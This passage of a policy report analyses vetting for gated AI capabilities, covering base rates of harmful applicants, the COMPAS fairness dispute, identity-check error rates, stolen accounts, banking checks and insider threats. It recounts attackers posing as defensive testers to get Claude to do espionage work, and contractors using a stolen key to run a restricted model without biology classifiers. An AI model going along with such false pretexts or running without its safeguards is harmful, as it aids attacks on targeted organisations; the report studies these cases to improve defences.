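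The 832 accounts give some idea of how uncertain the illustration is. If each belonged to a different person and one in 42 of those people applied to a programme with 100,000 applicants, about 20 applicants would be harmful. If all of them applied, the test would leave a risk of about 88 in 100,000 among approved users, almost nine times the supervised limit. The true number of harmful applicants could fall below this range, because many of those people would never submit to an identity check, or above it, because Anthropic has presumably not found every attacker.

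The counts for biology are even vaguer. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation from 25 July 2026 (date from CybersecAsia, *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*, 2026). Hundreds of users had reportedly asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025, and OpenAI suspended their accounts. Some of these users may have been curious or testing the model, and a competent attacker would have disguised the question.

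The share of applicants who are harmful depends both on how many dangerous people there are among the public and on how likely they are to apply compared with everyone else. Suppose that one person in a million wants to build a biological weapon, and that such people are 100 times as likely as anyone else to apply for a gated biology capability. About 10 in 100,000 applicants would then be harmful. Nobody has measured the real multiple, and it could be below one if people who intend harm are more reluctant than others to give their names.

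Vetting can also lower the base rate by deterring harmful applicants. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening might discourage untrustworthy people from applying for jobs and prompt others to confess, as long as people believed it worked. If fear of a check kept away half of the 20 harmful applicants, the risk per approved user would fall by half, even if the test were no more accurate. But the council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. A developer that stopped supervising users because they had passed vetting could face more risk than if it had skipped the vetting and kept supervising them.

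In biology, it may not even be clear who counts as a harmful applicant. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harm. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its published biology cases meant any harm. It also mentions Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. One of those researchers could have answered every question on an application form truthfully, so a developer would have had to investigate the institute to learn what the work was for.

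## Checking whether errors fall on particular groups

The 4,999 harmless people the developer refused in the earlier illustration might come evenly from every country and kind of employer, or mostly from a few. The test would have a specificity of 95% either way. To find out whether its errors fall mainly on particular groups, a developer has to count them separately for each group and decide which kind of error to compare. A long dispute over a tool used in American courts shows why that decision is difficult.

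### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10, of bias against Black people. ProPublica had obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later criminal records. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

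| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, scored 1 to 4 | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, scored 5 or more | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, scored 1 to 4 | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, scored 5 or more | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless people whom a test flags, which equals one minus the test's specificity. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a COMPAS score of 5 or more. COMPAS also missed a much larger share of white reoffenders than of Black reoffenders.

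Northpointe (now Equivant), the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Among defendants with higher scores, about the same share of each group reoffended, so a high score meant much the same thing for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed this for cutoffs at or above ProPublica's and found the scores roughly calibrated for both groups.

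Raising ProPublica's cutoff, which critics also thought was too low, did not remove the gap. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk. Differences in criminal history did not fully explain the gap either. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

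Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more serious error in ProPublica's data processing. ProPublica had kept some reoffenders whom its two-year rule should have excluded, which inflated the reoffending rate and the positive predictive values. This hardly affected the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

### Why both sides could be right

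Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected. If N people take a test, it correctly flags p × Se × N of them, where p is again the base rate and Se the sensitivity. For every true flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones, so a positive predictive value of 1% means 99 false flags for each true one. Multiplying these gives the number of false flags, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N harmless people gives the false positive rate:

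FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × Se

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value and sensitivity, their false positive rates must differ. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. That difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

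Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores that express a probability. Their requirements were that the scores be calibrated within each group, and that harmful people and harmless people each have the same average score in both groups.

The proof is short. Let a be the average score of harmful people and b the average score of harmless people. The average for a whole group is then p × a + (1 − p) × b. If the scores are calibrated, this must equal p, which means that:

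(1 − p) × b = p × (1 − a)

If a is less than 1, then p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − a). Since a and b are the same in both groups, p must be too. If a is 1, then b is 0, so every harmful person scores 1 and every harmless person scores 0. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. This result applies to both human reviewers and software.

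Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can all nearly hold only when base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect. This makes the theorem less restrictive for rare harms, because base rates of 4 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000 differ by only 0.03 percentage points. Two groups with those rates could have almost identical average risk scores. But a developer has to turn scores into approvals and refusals, and the difference between the groups can then become much larger.

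### Two groups of applicants

Suppose groups A and B each contain 100,000 applicants, of whom 40 in group A and 10 in group B are harmful. In both groups, the developer's test flags 80% of the harmful applicants (its sensitivity), and 1% of the applicants it flags are harmful (its positive predictive value). The developer refuses everyone the test flags.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful applicants | 40 | 10 |
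| Harmful applicants refused | 32 | 8 |
| Harmless applicants refused | 3,168 | 792 |
| Share of harmless applicants refused | 3.2% | 0.8% |

A flag is equally good evidence of danger in either group, yet the developer refuses harmless members of group A four times as often.

The developer could equalize the two groups' false refusal rates by lowering group A's to 0.8%. If it kept the positive predictive value at 1%, the sensitivity in group A would have to fall to 20%, and the developer would approve 32 of that group's harmful applicants instead of 8. It could instead raise group B's rate to 3.2%, but this would mean refusing about 2,400 more harmless people without helping anyone in group A.

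The better option is to gather more evidence about the people flagged in group A. If further review cleared 2,376 of the harmless people and none of the harmful ones, the false refusal rates would match, and the positive predictive value in group A would rise to about 3.9%. The extra review would cost money, and harmless members of group A would still wait longer for a decision, but the developer would not have to approve more harmful applicants or refuse more harmless ones.

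### Which measure matters

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that equal error rates are the wrong goal. It recommends estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and holding everyone to the same limit. The approval rule in the previous section works this way if the benefits and harms of approval are the same for everyone.

Under a single limit, error rates usually differ between groups because they depend on everyone in the group, including people whose cases are easy. Suppose thousands of obviously harmless students joined group A, and the developer approved them all. Group A's false refusal rate would fall, even though no earlier applicant's decision had changed. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a similar example about arrests for minor drug crimes.

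Equalising error rates can also lead to strange decisions. Using the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel considered a court that detained anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. The least harmful way for it to equalise false positive rates would be to set separate limits of 17% and 31% for the two racial groups, so it would release some people while detaining others who were less dangerous. The court could also equalise the rates by ignoring facts that distinguished Black defendants from one another, until its predictions for them were barely better than guessing.

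Hedden (2021) goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* and argues that error rates can differ without any unfairness, even when base rates are equal. In Hedden's example, everyone receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and goes to a randomly chosen room. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. Someone who reads the labels predicts heads for every coin above 50%.

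If the coins land heads as often as their labels predict, each room has 10 heads and 10 tails. The false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the predictor misses 10% of the heads in room A and 40% in room B. The predictor used the best available information and ignored which room each coin was in. Its error rates differ because room B's coins are harder to predict. Of the 11 statistical criteria that Hedden considers, the predictor meets only calibration within groups in this example.

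Critics have disputed both halves of this conclusion. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply written with three colleagues. The reply argues that predictions about people differ morally from predictions about coins, because they usually rely on how other, similar people behaved, whereas a coin's label describes only that coin. It concludes that equal error rates may still matter for predictions about people. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that even calibration is necessary, since people do not normally think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition, related to calibration, that is compatible with equal error rates, so the conflict depends partly on how strictly each condition is defined.

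Hertweck's objection applies strongly to vetted access, where a developer may refuse someone because of what it believes about other people with similar paperwork. A group of applicants may also be hard to predict because the developer asks for evidence they seldom have. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, though they don't prove it. A developer could reasonably hold everyone to the same risk limit and treat a large difference in false refusals between groups as a reason to look for better evidence about the group it wrongly refuses more often.

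### Employers, certificates and countries

A single limit is fair only if the risk estimates use what the developer could reasonably find out about each person. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank that estimates risk from an applicant's postcode alone can have perfectly calibrated scores and still refuse reliable borrowers because their neighbours default.

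A developer could do the same with countries. Suppose applicants from one country have an average risk of 4 in 10,000, and the limit for approval is 1 in 10,000. Half of them have a long record of reporting software flaws responsibly and a risk of 0.5 in 10,000. The other half have no such record and a risk of 7.5 in 10,000. A developer that looked only at the country would refuse them all, even though its risk estimate would be calibrated. If it also looked at their records, it could approve the half who have reported flaws responsibly.

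Ignoring a group characteristic can be unfair too. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a court that treated equal scores alike would have been harsher on women. Wisconsin uses separate instruments for men and women for this reason. Evidence might also predict misuse better in some countries than in others. For example, a missing certificate would be a weaker warning sign where few honest professionals can afford the exam. But developers would need outcome data from each country to measure this, and they have hardly any.

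A requirement can exclude a group without mentioning it. In 1955 the Duke Power Company, an electricity firm, began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which kept out most Black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that this was illegal discrimination, whatever the company's motives, because the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. American law applies this standard mainly to employment and housing, but the reasoning is useful for access schemes. If a certificate shows skill but does not predict good conduct, a developer can't justify excluding people who lack it on the grounds that doing so reduces misuse.

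Some of Anthropic's criteria for Red Team Access are easier to meet in particular countries. The accreditations it names for testing firms include CHECK, a British government scheme, and FedRAMP 3PAO, which belongs to an American one. Firms elsewhere can use other evidence, such as membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams. Anthropic also wants the name on each document to match the person or organisation it is verifying, which could cause trouble for people whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet.

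Other barriers are explicit. For example, Red Team Access and OpenAI's biology programme exclude individuals, and Anthropic at first limited its life-sciences access to US organisations. *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (April 2026), by the Pakistani advocacy group Digital Rights Foundation, objected to OpenAI's limits on GPT-Rosalind. It asked who decides which users are "legitimate" and what would happen to researchers outside Western institutions. It did not estimate how many researchers were affected, and counting refusals wouldn't show this either, because many people who know they are ineligible never apply.

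A rule that excludes a whole group, such as foreigners, has a false refusal rate of 100% for that group. Developers may have reasons for such a rule even if they don't think foreigners are more dangerous. They may be unable to check a foreign business registry, or expect that courts could not reach a user abroad. Banks have dropped whole classes of customer rather than assess each one, and governments can also impose limits, as the US did with a directive on foreign nationals in June 2026. But difficulty in checking someone is a reason to find a local university or professional body that can vouch for them, not evidence that they would misuse the capability.

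### Who fails identity checks

Before a developer considers their record, applicants usually have to prove their identity by photographing a document and taking a selfie. The US General Services Administration tested how well five commercial products check identity this way. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, by Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, reports results for 3,991 people from across the US and its territories, who used their own phones and genuine documents.

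The best product wrongly rejected 10.5% of these people, three others rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. The best product's rate did not differ statistically significantly by age, sex, race or skin tone. One of the middle three rejected 15.8% of people overall but more than 21% of Black people and of people with darker skin, a statistically significant difference. Another was more favourable to Asian American and Pacific Islander participants than to everyone else.

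Even using the product with the best rate, a developer that refused everyone who failed the check would turn away 10.5% of genuine applicants before assessing their risk. That is over three times the false refusal rate for group A in the earlier example and 13 times the rate for group B. Second attempts would help people who had taken a blurred photograph, but not those with a worn document or a poor camera. GSA planned to examine which steps fail most often and whether people with newer or more expensive phones do better. The question about phones matters for individual applicants to Anthropic, who need a phone with a camera in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie.

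The study may underestimate failures because it left out people who gave up partway through. It also had only 576 participants in the darkest skin-tone group, so it could have missed smaller differences. Fatima and colleagues did not name the products, so the results can't be applied to Persona, which checks identities for OpenAI. Since the study tested American documents, it gives no failure rate for a Pakistani passport or a Brazilian identity card.

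Face recognition can also make the opposite mistake and match photographs of two different people. In 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such difference between Asian and white faces.

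A false match lets an impostor pass as someone else, who may not notice until the impostor has used their name. Stricter matching would reduce this risk but reject more genuine people. A developer therefore has to ask its identity provider for the rates of both false matches and false rejections in every group, since a product may rarely reject a group's genuine members because its matching is loose enough to admit more impostors.

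### Why the base rates are uncertain

In the example of groups A and B, the developer knew how many harmful people each group contained. Nobody can be certain of that number even with criminal justice data, which partly reflect who gets caught. Chouldechova points out that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch a larger share of one group's offenders, that group will look more dangerous than it is.

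Bans from AI services have the same weakness. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100,000 people, 10 of whom misuse a model. If the developer watches group A more closely and catches eight people there but only two in group B, it will conclude that group A is four times as dangerous. If it then watches group A even more closely, the new bans will seem to confirm the mistake. Anthropic searches specifically for activity linked to institutions it considers adversarial. This may be sensible, but it makes the resulting cases a poor basis for comparing countries.

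The small number of harmful applicants would be a problem even if the developer caught all of them. With 5,000 applicants in each group and the original harmful shares, it should expect an average of 2 harmful applicants in group A and 0.5 in group B. Group A would have about a 13% chance of having none, and group B about a 39% chance of having at least one. A single year's cases could therefore make the safer group look more dangerous.

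The impossibility results give a developer only a limited defence. They explain why false refusal rates may differ between groups when base rates differ. If the true base rates are equal, a test with the same sensitivity and positive predictive value in both groups also has the same false positive rate. A developer that refuses one nationality four times as often therefore can't simply assume that its members are four times as likely to be harmful.

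### What a developer could measure and publish

A developer can't directly count its false refusals, but it can publish how many people in each group start an application, pass the identity check, get approved, and have a refusal reversed on appeal. It should also publish waiting times. Useful ways to group applicants include country, nationality, whether they are individuals or organisations, size and type of employer, and whether they have a certificate. Anthropic's page on its cyber programme gives no approval rates.

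Identity checks are easier to test because a developer can recruit people whose identities it already knows. It could pay volunteers in many countries to go through the real process with their own phones and documents, then publish the share of them that the process wrongly rejected. Most application forms don't record race or skin tone, but volunteers can report them, as GSA's participants did. The results should include volunteers who give up before finishing.

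NIST's *FRTE Demographics* offers a model for reporting the results. For each face recognition algorithm, it lists the lowest and highest error rates among groups defined by age, sex and region of birth, and the ratio between them, with a separate table for each of the two kinds of error. An access scheme could do the same for countries and types of employer, provided it also gave the number of applicants and a margin of error. If it refused 6 of 40 applicants from a country, the refusal rate would be 15%, but the 95% interval would run from about 7% to 29%.

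A developer could test reviewers by mixing pairs of invented applications in with the real ones, each pair differing only in the applicant's country or employer. If reviewers refuse one version more often, the difference must come from that detail. The developer would then have to show that the detail predicts misuse, or that a legal restriction or something else requires the difference. It could also have a second reviewer reassess a random sample of refusals without seeing the country, and check whether those applicants had stronger evidence that the form gave them no way to submit.

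## Impostors and borrowed accounts

The calculations so far hold only if the person a developer vets is the person who uses the account. If somebody else uses it, the prediction doesn't apply to them, however accurate it was about the applicant. They may have stolen the account, borrowed it from a colleague, or applied for it in someone else's name.

In the illustration with 100,000 applicants, vetting left a risk of about 2 in 100,000 among approved users. If one approved account in 1,000 ends up with someone else, and one in 20 of those people would cause serious harm, that adds a risk of 5 in 100,000, for a total of about 7. Raising the test's sensitivity from 90% to 99% would lower the total only to about 5 in 100,000. Halving the number of accounts that change hands would instead lower it slightly more, to about 4.6.

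### Applicants who want to pass

People who want a gated capability decide whether and when to apply and which documents to show, whereas other people compile a prisoner's parole file. Honest applicants need to know the entry criteria in advance, but once the criteria are published, dishonest applicants also know what to prepare.

Psychologists have measured how much people change their answers when they want something. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) found that job applicants scored almost half a standard deviation higher on conscientiousness and emotional stability than people who took the same kinds of test without a job at stake. A questionnaire that a developer tried out on volunteers could therefore work much less well once access depended on the answers.

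Even when applicants choose which evidence to submit, it can still be useful if harmful applicants find it harder to get. The economist Michael Spence explained why in 1973, using the example of education. A degree can help an employer identify able workers even if it taught them nothing, as long as able people find it easier to earn. Suppose that the paperwork for an access tier would cost an established testing firm $500, because the firm already has most of it, and would cost a criminal $50,000. A thief who expects to make $5,000 from the access won't apply, but a group that expects to make $1 million will. The requirement reduces the number of harmful applicants, but those who remain are the ones who expect to gain the most.

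Even a real record of good conduct can mislead. Anthropic describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the attacker could have truthfully told a developer about reporting flaws responsibly.

### Attackers who claimed to be defenders

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a spying campaign that it attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators posed as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude they were doing defensive testing. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the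 tactical work.

The attackers only had to get past the model, which couldn't check who employed them. Requiring proof of employment would at least have made their story harder to support. But a government can produce better evidence than most honest applicants have, so the case doesn't show that vetting would have kept this group out. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity, and banned the accounts as it identified them over the following ten days.

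### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without approval since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most restricted model at the time. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, and the source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

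Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic did not say in this statement whether the group's account was true.

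Anthropic gave more detail in its August risk report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises. After an outside tip in April, the company found that a small number of people working for its data-labelling vendors had used a security flaw to obtain an API key. They then ran models their jobs did not involve. They had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took the model's weights (the trained parameters, which would have let them run their own copy) or reached customer data.

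This is probably the incident that Bloomberg reported. Both accounts involve contractors and Mythos Preview, and the two weeks match the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's article. But The Next Web doesn't connect them, and the descriptions differ. Bloomberg's source described a group of forum members, while Anthropic described a few contractors. Anthropic has confirmed that people used Mythos Preview without permission, but it's unclear how many. The claim that the forum group meant no harm comes from Bloomberg's unnamed source.

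The same report disclosed a much larger gap in vetting. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. The setting that turned off the classifiers' blocking also turned off the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review.

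Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The result is reassuring, but tens of thousands of people had still been able to use models without the usual biology safeguards while Anthropic was vetting customers one at a time before granting them similar exemptions.

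Large customers create a similar problem. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at Anthropic's partner companies probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak almost inevitable. If 3,000 people each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%. With 75 people, the limit for Anthropic's Red Team Access, it would be about 7%. Vetting the companies more strictly would have done little to reduce this risk, because each company decides which of its employees use the model.

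### What banks have learned from checking customers

Banks have been checking customers for decades. The United States began requiring them to keep records that could help trace criminal money in 1970, and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, has set international standards since 1990. Under these standards, a bank must:

- verify each customer's identity using reliable, independent sources;
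- find out who ultimately owns or controls a customer that is a company;
- understand what the account is for;
- keep checking whether transactions fit what it knows about the customer;
- report suspicious activity to the authorities without telling the customer.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze much less than 1% of the criminal proceeds laundered through the financial system, and probably around 0.2%. In *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016), Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that authorities in the EU provisionally seized or froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%.

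Pol (2020), in *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?*, calculated that anti-money-laundering rules cost banks and other businesses more than a hundred times as much as authorities recover from criminals. The estimate is rough, because nobody knows how much criminal money exists and the cost figures rely on industry surveys. It also can't include crimes that people never attempted because they had nowhere safe to put the money. Even when a bank correctly reports a customer, authorities may recover nothing because the police lack the time to investigate. The low recovery rate is therefore strong evidence that most criminal money gets through, but weaker evidence that the checks achieve nothing.

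The costs are proportionally highest for small institutions. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 11 banks and reported in 2020 that complying with the main American anti-money-laundering law took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. An access scheme may also burden its smallest customers most, since a two-person security firm has to meet many of the same requirements as a bank with a compliance department.

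Criminals also use accounts that belong to other people. A money mule lets someone else move money through their bank account, often for a fee. The bank may have identified the mule correctly, and the mule may have had no criminal history when they opened the account. In a coordinated operation in 2023, police working with Europol identified 10,759 mules. The banks' identity checks helped police find these people afterwards but hadn't kept the criminals' money out.

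### How banks came to refuse whole groups

Banks have responded to the rules partly by avoiding customers who are expensive to check. This is called de-risking, which the US Treasury defines as ending or restricting relationships with broad categories of customers instead of assessing and managing each customer's risk.

In 2018, GAO estimated that 80% of banks along the US border with Mexico, where businesses handle a lot of cash, had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money-laundering risk. Many of those closures followed suspicious activity, as the rules intend. But about 80% of the banks also limited or refused accounts for types of customer they considered high risk, partly because such customers would attract more attention from regulators. Migrants use money transfer companies to send wages home, and a World Bank survey published in 2015 found that 28% of the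 companies that responded, and 45% of their agents, could no longer get banking services.

The Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor in these decisions. Suppose a small money transfer company brings a bank $5,000 a year and proper checks on it would cost $8,000. The bank loses money by keeping the account even if it is certain the company is honest. A bank also risks a heavy penalty for serving criminals (HSBC paid about $1.9 billion in 2012) but seldom pays anything for turning away an honest customer.

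AI developers face similar incentives. The approval rule in the earlier calculations counts the benefit to everyone, but a developer may earn only a monthly subscription from a researcher, which won't pay for many hours of review. If a scandal would cost the developer far more than a wrongful refusal, it has a commercial reason to exclude individuals, small firms or entire countries. A regulator or funder that wants these applicants assessed fairly may have to pay for the reviews, or allow a trusted body to check applicants for several developers.

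Identity checks make misuse harder and leave a record, both in banking and in vetted access, but they reveal little about intent. Developers that keep records have an advantage over banks because they can read what a user asked the model to do, while a bank usually sees only who paid whom and how much.

### Keeping other people out of approved accounts

The security requirements for access tiers are mostly meant to keep the approved person in control of the account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all require phishing-resistant authentication in at least some tiers, which ties the login to the genuine website. An attacker can collect an ordinary one-time code through a fake login page and use it on the real site, but a physical security key works only with the site where the user registered it. This protection fails if the owner willingly hands over the key.

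Anyone who copies an API key can use it. Anthropic reports that an attacker used one stolen customer key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, so this key gave access to a less restricted model. If the customer had replaced its keys every seven days, as the Cyber Verification Program requires, the stolen key would have stopped working within a week. A key stolen at a random moment would last three and a half days on average. That is still long enough for an automated attack, and a thief who remained inside the customer's systems might take the next key.

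Anthropic recommends that customers replace stored keys with Workload Identity Federation. The customer's software proves where it is running and receives a temporary credential, so there is no permanent key for a thief to copy.

Company-controlled devices let an employer lock a lost laptop, remove unsafe software and cut off someone who leaves. Limits on outgoing network traffic make it harder for an intruder to use an approved machine against outside targets. The customer has to carry out both measures, and Anthropic asks organisations to attest to them. If an attestation were false, the developer would have grounds to end the contract, but the account would lack these protections in the meantime.

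Anthropic also restricts sharing within a customer's organisation. In the two higher tiers, an administrator can add only members of the team named in the application, and every workspace loses access if the organisation exceeds its user limit. Defense Access is looser because, on a Team plan, it applies to every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work.

Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data, which gives it a chance to notice when activity on an account starts to look like someone else's. Organisations with an exemption can use the programme internally without data retention, so Anthropic has to rely more on them to notice an intruder.

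None of these customer requirements would have closed the route that Anthropic's contractors used in April, because the contractors weren't customers. A developer has to apply the same rules to its own staff and vendors, including the people it hires to test its safeguards.

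## Supervising approved users

Approving an applicant means predicting how that person will behave while the approval lasts. In the earlier illustration, vetting left about 2 harmful people in every 100,000 approved users. Suppose another 2 in 100,000 become harmful each year because they lose a job, fall into debt or take up a violent cause. After five years, there would be about 12 in 100,000, above the limit of 10 that the calculation allowed even with supervision. A better entry test would not have caught the people who became harmful later, because they were harmless when they applied.

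The US government licenses laboratories to work with dangerous pathogens through the Federal Select Agent Program. The program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* gives three examples of an insider threat: someone who joins a laboratory under false pretences to steal from it, an honest employee who is coerced or manipulated, and an employee who misuses a pathogen after a major life event. An entry check has a reasonable chance of stopping only the first.

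### The 2001 anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had prepared and posted them alone. Ivins had worked there since 1980. He died of an overdose in July 2008, after learning that prosecutors planned to indict him, so no court tested the evidence.

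The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the scientific evidence inconclusive on its own. It did not clear Ivins, because it covered only the biology, physics and chemistry. According to the National Academies, it left out behavioural evidence and traditional forensic evidence such as fingerprints and handwriting. Some people still believe he was innocent. If the FBI was right, a man whose employer had trusted him for 21 years carried out the country's worst bioterrorist attack.

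In 2009, at the Justice Department's request, a federal judge authorised a panel to study Ivins's mental health and draw lessons from it. The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel reported in March 2011 that the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented", as KUNC (2011) relates. CBS News' *Panel* describes what the panel thought had gone wrong:

- Ivins left his psychiatric history off the medical forms he filled in each year.
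- He did name a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he joined the laboratory, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records, although he had signed several waivers of medical privacy.
- In his last months at work, many colleagues saw his condition deteriorate, including a black eye from a drunken fall, and did not report it.

The Army did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. It granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the attacks, and let him work with the strain of anthrax used in the letters until November 2007, when the FBI searched his house. He lost access to all laboratories in March 2008, after failing to report an accident promptly.

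The panel made two claims that need different amounts of evidence. The first is that Ivins's history would have disqualified him from a "secret" clearance, and so from working with anthrax, if anyone had known about it. That claim depends only on the rules and the records. An investigator who never calls a psychiatrist named on a form has done a poor job, whatever the applicant does later.

The other claim, that someone could have anticipated the attacks, is much more open to hindsight bias. The panel began with the man the FBI had blamed and searched his past for signs of danger, and its chairman had advised the FBI during the investigation. Colleagues in the 1990s, without that starting point, knew a mildly eccentric man who juggled at children's parties and wrote poems for departing coworkers. If 5% of a workforce of 10,000 have a comparable psychiatric history and one employee will commit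 an attack, then even if the attacker is certain to be among those 500, the other 499 are harmless. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), the panel did not try to construct a profile of a bioterrorist, and none of its members believes that such a profile exists.

A rule that disqualified people for psychiatric treatment could also make a laboratory less safe, since staff would have a reason to avoid or hide treatment. An AI developer can learn more from the missed leads. Ivins's employer relied on him to disclose facts that would have lost him his job, and on friends to report him.

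### Checking people who handle dangerous pathogens

Congress tightened control over dangerous pathogens in 2002. Anyone who could get hold of a "select agent", such as anthrax or the toxin ricin, now needs approval after an FBI security risk assessment. This includes cleaners and repair staff, unless an approved person escorts them or the laboratory secures the material first.

The assessment is an electronic records check. Staff at the FBI compare the applicant's details and fingerprints with criminal records, wanted lists, immigration databases and the bureau's own files. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* lists the facts that automatically bar someone. They include:

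- an indictment or conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- unlawful drug use;
- commitment to a mental institution;
- a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces;
- membership of a terrorist organisation;
- nationality of a country that the US lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a permanent US resident.

The programme may also refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of involvement in terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

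An approval lasts at most three years, down from five before June 2011. The FBI also keeps applicants' fingerprints on file so that a new arrest or conviction between renewals triggers an alert, according to its *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submission* (2024). Each assessment costs the bureau about $266.

The Federal Select Agent Program refuses very few applicants. In 2023, it granted 2,796 approvals, including renewals, and barred 17 people, seven of them because of a serious conviction. That is a refusal rate of about 0.6%. In 2024, 8,902 people had active assessments and it denied access to 18.

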